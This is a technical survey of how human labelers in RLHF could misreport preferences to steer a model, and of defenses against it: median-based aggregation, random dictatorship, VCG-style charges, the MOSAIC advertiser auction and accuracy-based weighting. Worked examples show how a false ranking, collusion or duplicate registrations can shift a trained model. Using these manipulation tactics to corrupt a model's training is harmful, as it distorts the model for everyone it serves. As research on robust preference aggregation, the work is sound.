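A labeler who wants to manipulate a model needs to know roughly how the developer combines the labels and what other labelers will say, or the lie can backfire. Suppose the two supporters of B again report B, C, A, but two of the other three labelers rank the responses A, C, B and the third ranks them C, A, B. If everyone had answered honestly, Borda count would have chosen A, the two supporters' second choice. Their lie makes C, their last choice, win instead, with an average win rate of 0.6 against 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B.

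The labeler also has to care about the finished policy and report the same false preferences across many comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model leaves out the effort of reading, which the model proposed by Manyika and colleagues includes.

Paid workers on a large project probably don't fit these assumptions well. They seldom use the finished model, the company doesn't need to tell them how it combines their answers, and each of them has little influence on a pooled reward. If each of the 115 labelers behind HH-RLHF had supplied an equal share of the comparisons for every pair, one labeler could have changed a response's win rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. That could change which response won only if the two were nearly tied, and the labeler would have to know which pairs were that close.

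The assumptions fit small expert panels, organized groups, and labelers who are also users with a stake in the result better. A public leaderboard could attract people who want a particular model to win. Methods that learn a separate reward for each person may also be more vulnerable to misreporting than pooled training, since a single labeler who seems to care intensely can outweigh many others.

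The evidence that labelers do misreport is much weaker than the case that they could. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that labelers "might" misreport to strengthen biases they favor, and support their argument with constructed examples instead of data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but bases this on the Borda result, which shows only that lying can benefit a labeler. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) says recent studies find that selfish workers "may" misreport to gain influence or payment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that labelers "may be inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated". A developer can't learn from these statements how often labelers lie to change a model, or how much difference it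 makes.

Money alone could explain the reported abuses at Scale AI, so they don't establish that labelers had any other motive. Researchers also study how much damage an attacker can do by deliberately changing some share of the training labels, whatever the motive.

This kind of lying would be hard to detect in ordinary labels, because Dan's false answers look just like those of someone who honestly dislikes warmth and would be just as consistent. A developer could learn more by randomly splitting labelers into two groups, telling one that their answers will affect a model they will later use and the other that their answers will have no effect, and comparing the groups' labels on the same pairs. A difference could also mean that people read more carefully when their answers count, so the developer could check whether the groups differ mainly on pairs where a lie would help the labeler,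 such as A against C.

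## Aggregating by the median labeler

Dan's lie worked because the method averaged labelers' weights. Exaggeration hardly moves a median, so Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in a training method that limits what a labeler can gain by lying. Their method requires strong assumptions, and a minority's intense preferences can have no effect on the result.

### The median on one feature

Suppose three labelers give warmth weights of 2, 1 and −1, so the third wants a less warm model. The mean weight is 0.67 and the median is 1. Both are positive, so the developer makes the model warm using either one. If the third labeler reports −6 instead, the mean falls to −1 and the model turns cold, but the median is still 1. This labeler can move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which raises the median when the labeler wants it lower.

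The economist Hervé Moulin analyzed rules like this in 1980. The median is strategyproof when the options lie along a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favorite point on either side. If the number of labelers is even, the developer has to decide in advance which of the two middle values to use, because averaging them would bring back the incentive to misreport. For example, if two labelers favor 1 and −0.5, the average is 0.25, but the second could pull it down to −0.5 by reporting −2.

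Taking the median would also have prevented the labeler who claimed to love semicolons from changing the result. The other ten gave semicolons no weight, so the median is zero even if the eleventh reports the maximum of 10.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The method's name refers to maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), the weights that make a person's choices most probable. The developer has to know which labeler gave each label, and then proceeds as follows:

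1. For each labeler, fit a separate list of weights to that person's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that the person's labels can't rule out. With n comparisons per labeler, the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.
3. Take one list of weights from every labeler's confidence set and find the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of possible medians.
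4. For each policy, find the possible median that gives it the lowest score.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$\hat\pi \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta \in M}\; \theta \cdot z_\pi$$

where M is the set of possible medians, θ is one of them, and z_π lists the average value of each feature in policy π's responses.

The honest weights are again 2, 1 and −1, and warmth ranges from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm). If each estimate is accurate to within 0.3, the median is between 0.7 and 1.3, so the method makes the model fully warm. If the estimates are accurate only to within 1.2, the median could be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2. Full warmth might then score as low as −0.2 and full coldness as low as −2.2, so the method chooses neutral warmth (0), which always scores 0.

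This caution makes the method only approximately strategyproof. The labeler with a weight of 1 gets 0 from the neutral policy and would get 1 from a fully warm one. If they exaggerate how much they like warmth by answering as though their weight were 1.5, the lowest possible median rises to 0.3 and the model becomes fully warm.

### How the method escapes the impossibility result

No strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare in general, so Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of policies. They assume that the average feature values these policies can achieve form a box (or a hyperrectangle, with many features), which means a policy can combine any achievable amount of warmth with any achievable amount of detail.

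Each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of the features, so a labeler who likes warmth wants more of it no matter how detailed the model is. If the estimates are accurate, the median rule therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, between as much of it as possible and as little as possible. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting their preference.

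The impossibility proof treats each response as its own feature, so a policy can produce one response more often only by producing others less often. The policies it uses therefore don't fill a box.

Without the box, labelers can manipulate the median too. Dan's weights for detail and warmth were (1, 0) and Wendy's were (0, 1). Add a third labeler with weights (2.5, 1). Response a again has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0):

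| | Median weights | Score of a | Score of b | Dan's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, from a |
| Dan reports (2.5, 0) | (2.5, 1) | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.75, from b |

If the model could combine the detail of b with the warmth of a, it would do so in both cases, and Dan's lie would gain him nothing.

Language models often can't combine features so freely, since no response is both very short and very thorough. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also links features, because changing one leaves less room to change the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted policies, and utilities that aren't weighted sums, to future work.

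### What a labeler can still gain

Given the box, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i gains no more from misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features, k the number of labelers, n the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and δ the chance of failure the developer accepts. C is a constant, and κ_i is lower when the comparisons cover the possible policies better. Four times as many comparisons per labeler would halve the bound.

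The constant grows in proportion to 2 + e^U + e^(−U), where U is the largest absolute utility that any response can have. Raising U from 1 to 5 means that the same guarantee takes about 870 times as many comparisons, again because the Bradley-Terry curve is flat at its ends.

Coverage has an exact definition:

$$\kappa_i \;=\; \max_{\pi}\sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,z_\pi}, \qquad \Sigma_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j x_j^{\top}$$

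where x_j is the difference in features between the two responses in labeler i's comparison j. Suppose detail and warmth each range from 0 to 1, and the two responses in every comparison differ by 1 on just one of them. If half the comparisons test each feature, κ_i is 2. If only 2% test warmth, κ_i rises to 7.1, and the labeler has to make about 13 times as many comparisons to get the same bound.

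The maximum is taken over all policies, whereas standard guarantees for honest labelers require only that the data cover the best policy. If that policy has full detail and no warmth, its coverage figure is about 1.0 even when warmth appears in only 2% of comparisons. But a strategyproof method must make honesty each labeler's best strategy whatever the others report, and their reports could lead to a very warm policy, which the data cover poorly. If honesty only has to be the best strategy when everyone else is honest too, it is enough for the data to cover the policy learned from honest labels.

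The developer controls coverage by choosing which pairs to show labelers. A labeler can't make κ_i worse by lying, because κ_i doesn't depend on the labeler's answers.

### The bound on lost welfare

The second guarantee compares the method's average welfare with the best achievable. If everyone is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^{*}$$

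where C₁ and C₂ are constants and κ*_i is the coverage figure for the best policy alone. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and it supposedly shrinks as labelers are added. The second comes from errors in estimating people's weights, and it grows with the number of labelers.

That growth makes the guarantee very weak in practice. With 100 labelers, 15 features, a 5% chance of failure, and C₂ and κ* both set to 1, each labeler would have to make about 23 million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1.

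The true loss may be much smaller, because the proof adds up all the labelers' errors. On a single feature, if every labeler's estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, the median is also within 0.1, however many labelers there are. An experiment could show how the method performs with a realistic amount of data, but the preprint contains none, and the NeurIPS 2025 abstract by Kleine Buening and colleagues describes only theoretical results.

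### Intense minorities

For some populations, the loss remains however many labelers there are and however many comparisons each makes, contrary to what the first term implies. Suppose two-thirds of labelers give sarcasm a weight of 0.1 and the other third give it −5. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −1.6, regardless of the number of labelers. If sarcasm ranges from −1 to 1, the method sets it to 1, for an average welfare of −1.6, whereas setting it to −1 would have given +1.6.

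The paper's stated assumptions allow this population. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that weights have a maximum size and, for this step, that each labeler is drawn independently from a population where extreme weights are rare. Any population with a maximum weight meets the condition on extreme weights.

The mistake is in the proof that the median approaches the mean. The proof assumes that well under half of labelers have a weight more than some amount t above the population mean. In the sarcasm example, two-thirds of labelers have weights 1.7 above the mean, so this step fails.

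The welfare guarantee therefore needs another assumption. With unlimited comparisons, the method finds the best policy if, for every feature, most labelers' weights have the same sign as the mean weight. That is plausible when weights are spread fairly evenly around the mean, but a minority with strong preferences can easily make it false. In the college-aid example, the median student prefers other content, and a sincere ten-point preference for the grants affects the median no more than a false one would. The model therefore never mentions the grants, just as under pooled training.

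Exaggeration can then also do harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a labeler who overstates a preference without changing its direction never lowers average welfare and only protects the right decision from noise. But suppose the developer can estimate the sarcasm weights only to within 0.3. The median weight could then be negative, so the method keeps the model neutral and average welfare is 0. If the majority answer as though their weight were 1, the model becomes fully sarcastic and average welfare falls to −1.6.

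Taking the median feature by feature can even make everyone worse off. Suppose three labelers each want a different addition to a chatbot's answers: citations, worked examples or definitions. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and each labeler gives their favorite a weight of 5 and the other two, which they see as clutter, weights of −1. The median weight on every feature is −1, so the model leaves all three out and every labeler gets a reward of 0. Fully including all three would give each labeler 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

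Two of these labelers could also agree to support each other's additions. They would get 4 each, and the third would get −2. The guarantee covers only a labeler acting alone, so it doesn't prevent such deals.

A developer who has fitted each labeler's weights can compare the median with the mean on each feature. If the two have opposite signs, a minority has reported strong preferences that the median overrides, but the developer can't tell from the labels whether those preferences are sincere.

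### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by treating a model's work as a series of choices between two responses. For question z, let α_z be the difference in features between the responses and p_z the chance that the policy picks the first. The policy's impact is

$$\psi \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac{1}{2})\,\alpha_z\big]$$

A policy's impact is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Multiplying each number by a person's weight on that feature and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss compared with flipping a coin on every question. If the first response is always one unit warmer than the second and the policy always picks it, the impact on warmth is ½. Someone with a weight of 2 on warmth then gains 1, and someone with a weight of −1 loses ½.

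The paper describes all strategyproof rules in terms of option sets. A labeler's option set is a menu determined by other people's reports, and the rule must always give the labeler their favorite item from it. The median on a line meets this condition. If the others report 2 and −1, the result can be anything from −1 to 2, and someone whose favorite value is 1 gets it by reporting 1. Under the mean, that person could also get 1, but only by reporting 2.

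Menus help to test whether a rule is strategyproof, but they don't produce a list of the rules that are. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing every strategyproof rule is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options. They study two kinds of strategyproof rule that a developer could use in practice.

In voting by issue, labelers report only which response they prefer for each question, so they cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel. Extra votes never reduce a response's chances, and a unanimous choice always wins. A majority vote on each question is one example of this kind of rule.

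A random dictatorship picks a labeler by lottery and follows that person's choice. The developer fixes the odds before seeing any reports. If 80% of labelers prefer a response and all have equal odds, the model chooses it 80% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer can use one model that answers partly at random instead of a separate model for each labeler. This model can give every person the same average utility as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, but it may answer particular questions differently than the lottery would.

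In the college-aid example, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | How often the model gives grant information | Utility to the 80% | Utility to the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | Always | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Majority vote or median | Never | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random dictatorship | 20% of the time | 0.8 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Coin flip | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 5 | 1.4 |

Labelers can manipulate only one of these rules, the one that maximizes average welfare. A random dictatorship leaves low-income students better off than a majority vote does, but both rules produce lower average welfare than a coin flip, which doesn't take anyone's preferences into account.

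Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, typically when a few people care a lot and most people lean slightly the other way. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee of 1/k because they measure welfare relative to the coin flip, so a rule can score below zero. The random dictatorship scores −0.36 in the college-aid example, where the best possible score is +0.6.

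They also prove that the loss is small when people want similar things. It is at most the product of two distances: the average distance between a labeler's weights and the group's mean weights, and the largest distance between any two achievable impacts.

### Pooled training as a lottery

If each labeler's share of the comparisons is the same for every question, pooled training in this model approaches a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, as labelers become more decisive. When choices are noisier, a labeler always gains by picking a favorite more often than they honestly would. There is no best exaggeration, because a slightly bigger one would always do slightly better.

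Wojtowicz and colleagues can find pooled training strategyproof because they assume that the model chooses between two responses with the same probabilities the reward model predicts. A false vote for C over A then just makes the model choose C more often, which B's supporters don't want. In the earlier example, B's supporters gained by ranking A last, even though everyone always picked their favorite, because standard RLHF goes on to train a policy to raise its score. That last step turned a modest change in the scores into an almost complete switch from A to B.

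### Tests on people's choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the rules on four datasets of people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and less when majorities were larger. The pattern behind the worst case, an intense minority facing a mild majority, didn't arise. But pooled training, the random dictatorship and the policy with the highest average welfare each left some of the 2,387 labelers in the chatbot data, which came from Community Alignment, worse off than coin flips would have.

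Minorities with intense preferences may be hard to detect in these datasets. The researchers estimated each person's weights from pairwise choices, which reveal little about very strong preferences, and their fitting method penalized large weights. Both would make intense preferences look milder. In a sample of people from the trolley dataset, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of the choices left out of the fitting.

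A developer who wants to protect such a minority can maximize average welfare while requiring a minimum level of welfare for each person. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the chatbot data, nobody fell below the minimum, but average welfare dropped as they raised the minimum. Max-min is a special case of this approach, so labelers again have a reason to appear worse off than they are.

In an earlier version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting wasn't yet a major issue for chatbots. They expected the problem to grow as algorithms make more consequential decisions and the people affected openly contest how those algorithms should behave.

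## Charging groups for influence over the model

The median rule resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. A developer who wants strong preferences to count can instead charge for influence, so that a group pays whenever its report changes the model in a way that leaves other groups worse off. The limit on strategyproof methods doesn't apply here because it covers only methods that don't charge anyone.

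### Paying for the loss to others

The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Each party reports what every option is worth to it in money. The provider picks the option with the highest total and charges each party the loss its report causes the others:

$$p_i \;=\; \max_{\theta}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(\theta) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(\theta^*)$$

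Here v_j(θ) is the value that party j reports for model θ, and θ* is the model the provider picks. The first sum is the highest total reported value the other parties could have had if party i had not taken part.

Suppose three groups commission one model, and the provider can build either A or B:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Charge if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
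| Group 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A is worth 5 to group 1, while B is worth 3 to group 2 and 1 to group 3. A wins by 5 to 4. Without group 1, the others would have got B, worth 4 to them, so group 1 pays 4 and comes out 1 ahead. Groups 2 and 3 don't change the result and pay nothing. If group 2 claims that B is worth 6 to it, B wins by 7 to 5. Groups 1 and 3 then get 1 from B instead of the 5 they would have got from A without group 2, so group 2 pays 4 for something worth 3 to it.

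Ausubel and Milgrom give a short proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that honest reporting is always a party's best strategy. After the charge, a party is left with its own true value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its report can't affect. The provider maximizes the total of the reported values, so if a party reports honestly, the provider maximizes that party's own payoff, whatever the others report.

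### Groups that share a fine-tuned model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend VCG charges to RLHF. They imagine groups with similar values but different priorities, such as hospitals in one city, that share a model because separate ones would cost too much. Each group reports its number of members, w_i, and a reward model. In one version, every group's favorite response scores 1 and no response scores below 0. The provider then trains the model that maximizes

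$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\theta) \;-\; D(\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{init}})$$

where v_i is the average reward that each member of group i gets, and D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Without charges, lying usually pays. Sun and colleagues proved that a group can gain, whatever the others report, if it prefers some responses to others but sees some value in all of them. It only has to understate the value of its least favorite. (The proof assumes that training never rules out any response completely.)

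For example, take two groups of one member each and a starting model that writes responses x and y equally often. Group 1 values x at 1 and y at 0.5, and group 2 values them the other way around. The penalty is the usual Kullback-Leibler one, with τ at 0.4:

| | Both groups honest | Group 1 claims that y is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model writes x | 50% | 78% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
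| Value to group 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Group 1's charge | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Group 1's value after the charge | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The lie gets group 1 a better model, but it raises the group's charge by more than the improvement is worth. The charge follows the VCG formula, with the penalty included in the others' total. Under this scheme, every group does best by honestly reporting both its reward model and its size, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

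An honest group also does at least as well as it would with a model trained only for the others, but it can do worse than it would with the starting model. In the example, honest reports cancel out, so training changes nothing, yet each group pays 0.07.

The provider has little freedom to choose different charges. If small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, as they do with the Kullback-Leibler penalty, any other scheme that gives groups no reason to lie must charge each group the same amount as this one, plus a sum that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The standard uniqueness proof needs a set of possible reports without gaps, so it doesn't apply directly to group sizes, which are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues get around this by considering a group that likes all responses equally. Such a group has no effect on the model whatever size it reports, which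 links the charges for different sizes.

The scheme covers only objectives that add up the groups' values. For max-min training, the provider would need a different payment rule, if one exists.

### Noisy reports

A provider never knows a group's reward function exactly. Sun and colleagues proved that if the provider's reward model is within ε of the reported one for every response, group i can gain at most 2w_iε on average by misreporting its preferences. A group of 100 members (w_i = 100) could therefore gain up to 10 with an error of 0.05, compared with the 100 that the best possible model would be worth to it. Whether the group would try depends on how hard it is to find a misreport that benefits it.

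The provider could also estimate each group's values from comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems such as deciding when households should run their appliances, where people can say which schedule they prefer but can't easily put a price on each one. The method fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and computes VCG charges or payments from the estimates. With high probability, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per person.

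Unlike the median rule, this method aims for the best total outcome and doesn't need features that combine freely. But it assumes that the planner can pay or charge people and knows how consistently each of them chooses. Without knowing that consistency, the planner would again mistake a careful person for someone with strong preferences. Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated electricity markets, not language models.

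### What the fine-tuning experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested their charges with Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other cared about overall quality. To avoid training a new model for every possible report, they trained one model for each reward, blended them in different proportions, and chose the best blend for each set of reports.

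In the experiments, a group could lie by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much it disliked what the other group wanted. Either lie could get the group a model it liked better, but the charge removed the advantage in every case.

A further test used three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, which wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humor respectively. When the first group tripled its reported size, the model's value to it rose from 1.05 to 4.00, but the group's charge rose from 0.62 to 6.51. It therefore lost 2.51 instead of gaining 0.43, and the total welfare of the three groups fell from 6.94 to 4.00. Overstating its size by half changed nothing, because it still led to the same blend.

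These tests show that simple lies can noticeably change a real language model. They are weaker evidence that charges make people honest, because the groups were simulated and the theorem already implies that a group can't gain by lying when the provider finds the best blend and computes the charges exactly.

### Charging for opinions

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, designed charges for individual labelers. Each labeler divides 100% among the possible answers according to how much they favor each, and a rule combines these opinions into one. One possible rule takes the lowest percentage anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If there are two answers, and one labeler favors the first at 60% while all the others favor it at 20%, honest reports give that answer 33%. The labeler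 who favors it can raise this to the 60% they wanted by claiming about 87%.

Park and colleagues assume that a labeler's loss is the distance between their own opinion and the combined one. To prevent misreporting, they choose the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from the reported opinions and charge each labeler for the extra distance their report causes the others. Honesty is then every labeler's best strategy. Different measures of distance lead to different ways of averaging opinions, so the developer still has some choice in how to average them.

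Under one such measure, the combined opinion of three labelers at 60%, 20% and 20% is their ordinary average, 33%. If the first labeler claims 100%, the average rises to 47%. This reduces that labeler's loss by 0.11 but adds 0.22 to the charge. The charge therefore works if every labeler values a unit of distance at the same known amount of money. A labeler who cares ten times as much would gain 1.1 from the lie, more than the added charge, and the company can't tell from the labelers' reported opinions how much any of them cares.

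Honest disagreement also costs money under this scheme. The first labeler pays 0.087 for an honest answer, while the other two pay 0.019 each.

### Charging advertisers

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answer to a user's question. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate answer, or supplies its own language model so the platform can work out those values. The auction is designed to maximize the usual RLHF objective, with the advertisers' total reward in place of the labelers'.

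Ordinary VCG charges don't work well here because they guarantee honesty only if the platform finds the best possible policy, and training a new model for every question is impractical. MOSAIC instead generates a limited number of candidate answers and picks one at random, giving answer y a weight of

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big)$$

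where π_ref is the ordinary chatbot, π_gen is the model that wrote the candidates, and r_i is advertiser i's reward. The first factor corrects for candidates that the ordinary chatbot would seldom write, such as ones that mention a brand. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the best policy.

The platform sets the charges using a method that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987, which makes honesty an advertiser's best strategy for any set of candidates, however small. In effect, the platform can find an exact solution for a small set of candidates instead of approximating one for a larger set.

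Suppose there is one advertiser and τ is 1. Without the advertiser, the chatbot is equally likely to give either of two answers. One mentions the advertiser's product and is worth 2 to the advertiser, and the other is worth nothing. The auction raises the chance of the first answer from 50% to 88%, and the advertiser pays 0.33. It pays even without a rival because it has changed how likely the chatbot is to give each answer.

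An advertiser that sees some value in every candidate answer can expect to at least break even, but one that dislikes some of them may lose money. Staying out of the auction doesn't protect it either, because the chatbot might still recommend a competitor. Soumalias and colleagues tested the auction on 50 questions with two invented advertisers each. With 20 candidates, the auction almost matched their estimate of the best policy and used about as much computing as five ordinary answers.

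Users don't report anything in this auction. Their interests count only through the penalty for moving away from the ordinary chatbot, and the platform, which collects the charges, sets the size of that penalty.

### Who should pay

Charging for influence suits customers and organizations that commission a model together, because they will use the model, expect to pay for it, and are few enough for the provider to know who they are.

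Charging for influence suits hired labelers poorly. Most have no reason to buy influence over a model they seldom use, and the company would have to take the charges out of their wages. Effort bonuses and peer prediction address their incentives more directly. Park and colleagues argue that their charges are feasible, since a government could impose them as taxes and a large AI company could use negative payments. A company could add a fixed wage to the negative payments without affecting labelers' honesty, but those with unusual opinions would still earn the least.

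Charges also fail if anyone can influence the model without paying them. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product may find it cheaper to secretly hire some of the labelers than to join as a customer and pay for the change.

Even among customers, the amount a group will pay depends on its wealth as well as its needs. In the college-aid example with 100 students, grant information is worth a total of 200 to the low-income students, and other content is worth 80 to the rest. If everyone could pay in proportion to what they would gain, grant information would win, and the low-income students would pay 80 as a group, or 4 each. But if they could offer only a tenth as much for the same benefit, they would offer 20 in total and lose.

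The provider can correct for this by giving a poorer group extra weight, as long as it fixes the weight in advance and divides the group's charge by it. With a weight of 5, the low-income students' offer would count as 100, and they would win and pay 0.80 each. The provider would then have to check who has a low income, since others would have an incentive to claim the discount.

Sun and colleagues' scheme has a similar problem, because it treats every member's favorite response as worth the same amount of money. A hospital willing to pay twice as much per doctor would do best by reporting twice as many doctors as it has. The provider can prevent this by verifying the number of doctors, but then the hospital can't express how much it values the model.

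VCG charges may also fail to cover the cost of training. If every group wants the same model, no group changes the result and nobody pays. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two licenses in which one bidder offers $2 billion for the pair and two others each offer $2 billion for a single license. The two single-license bidders win and pay nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this weakness decisive against VCG in most practical applications. The provider could add a fixed fee for each group without giving groups a reason to lie, but some groups might then pay more than the model is worth to them.

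### Collusion and false identities

The guarantee of honesty holds only for groups acting alone. In the example with models A and B, suppose groups 2 and 3 both claim that B is worth 6 to them. B wins by 12 to 5. Neither group pays anything, because the other's claim of 6 would have been enough to beat group 1's claim of 5. Together they get a model worth 4 to them for free, and group 1 loses a model worth 5 to it.

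Groups that share a model and have a common goal gain by overstating their values. Two of them can be enough to outweigh any number of honest groups, unless the provider caps their claims. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) analyzes auctions in which colluding bidders instead understate their values to pay less. Collusion there does substantial harm only when the coalition is large, but that result doesn't carry over to a shared model.

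Group 2 doesn't need a partner if it can register twice. Two accounts that each claim 6 for B would win it for free. Registering twice can also backfire, as *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) illustrates for auctions. If each account claims only 2.1, B still wins, but removing either account would change the result, so each pays 1.9. The group then pays 3.8 in total for B, which is worth only 3 to it.

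A group can pay less by splitting up, even when nobody lies about their preferences. The low-income students owe 80 if they join as one group but nothing if they join separately, because no single student changes the result. A hospital could do the same by registering each department as a separate customer. Some mechanisms prevent gains from false names, but *VCG Under False-name Attacks* says their main drawback is low welfare. A provider with a few corporate customers can rely on contracts and identity checks more easily than a public website.

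### Retraining without each group

To calculate a group's charge, the provider needs to know how well the other groups would have done without it. The provider therefore has to train one model per group besides the one it will use, which means ten more models for ten groups and a thousand more for a thousand individual labelers.

Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use whichever intermediate version saved during the main training run is best for the other groups. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects those versions, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed. Or, for each group, the provider can train a model without that group and stop early. This preserves honesty in theory, but the charge may be negative, in which case the provider owes the group money.

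Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, point out that VCG has to find the best outcome, which is infeasible in many complex problems. This makes the main training run a problem too, because fine-tuning finds a good model but not necessarily the best one. A group could therefore sometimes gain by telling a lie that happens to steer training toward a better result. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* argues more generally that preserving honesty has limited value if it means neglecting other practical concerns. A provider could avoid much of the difficulty by offering a short list of finished models and charging groups for their influence over which one it adopts. It could then find the best option and calculate every charge exactly, without retraining.

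## Weighting labelers by their track record

Charging labelers for influence is awkward when they are hired workers or ordinary users. A developer can instead give more weight to labelers whose past answers turned out to be accurate. This works only if the developer can later find out which answers were right.

### Earning weight through accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model this as a game that repeats over T rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, N labelers see the same pairs of responses. For each pair, labeler i reports a number r_i between 0 and 1, the chance that the first response is better. The system averages the reports by weight, fine-tunes the language model on the averages with DPO, and releases it. Customers' experience then reveals which response was better, giving an outcome o of 1 for the first response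 or 0 for the second. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1, which the system updates after each round:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,(r_i-o)^2\big)$$

If a round has several pairs, the formula uses the labeler's average squared error. The step size α sets how much errors lower a labeler's weight. Every labeler's weight falls over time, but accurate labelers' weights fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

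The labelers in this game want as much weight as possible over all the rounds, and will misreport if that gets them more. Suppose a labeler believes that the first response has a 70% chance of being better:

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected squared error is 0.21 plus the squared distance between the report and the belief, so the labeler minimizes it by reporting honestly. Scoring methods with this property are called proper scoring rules. Absolute error isn't one, because it rewards this labeler for claiming to be certain.

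Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, modeled repeated predictions by forecasters who want their reports to carry more weight, and showed that this update keeps them honest. They note that the poll aggregator FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives an event a 49% chance and another is certain of it. Under absolute error, the first does best by reporting 0%, so the two reports tie, whereas honest reports would have clearly favored the event.

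Even a small change to the formula can remove the incentive to report honestly. A popular method called Hedge multiplies each weight by e raised to the power of −α times the squared error. If α is 1, the labeler who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.81.

### Regret

Regret measures how much worse the system does than it would have done by following the best single labeler from the start. With one pair per round, it is

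$$R(T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar r_t-o_t)^2 \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}(b_{i,t}-o_t)^2$$

where r̄_t is the weighted average report in round t and b_{i,t} is labeler i's true belief.

Suppose one of five labelers always reports the correct answer and the other four always report 0.5. With equal weights, the average report is 0.6 when the answer is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0, so the squared error is 0.16 in every round. The best labeler makes no errors, so regret is 80 after 500 rounds and 800 after 5,000. Hao and Duan's rule, with the step sizes they recommend for each number of rounds, has a regret of about 15 and 48, respectively.

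They prove that when labelers are honest, regret under the rule never exceeds

$$\frac{\ln N}{\alpha}+\frac{9\,\alpha T}{8}$$

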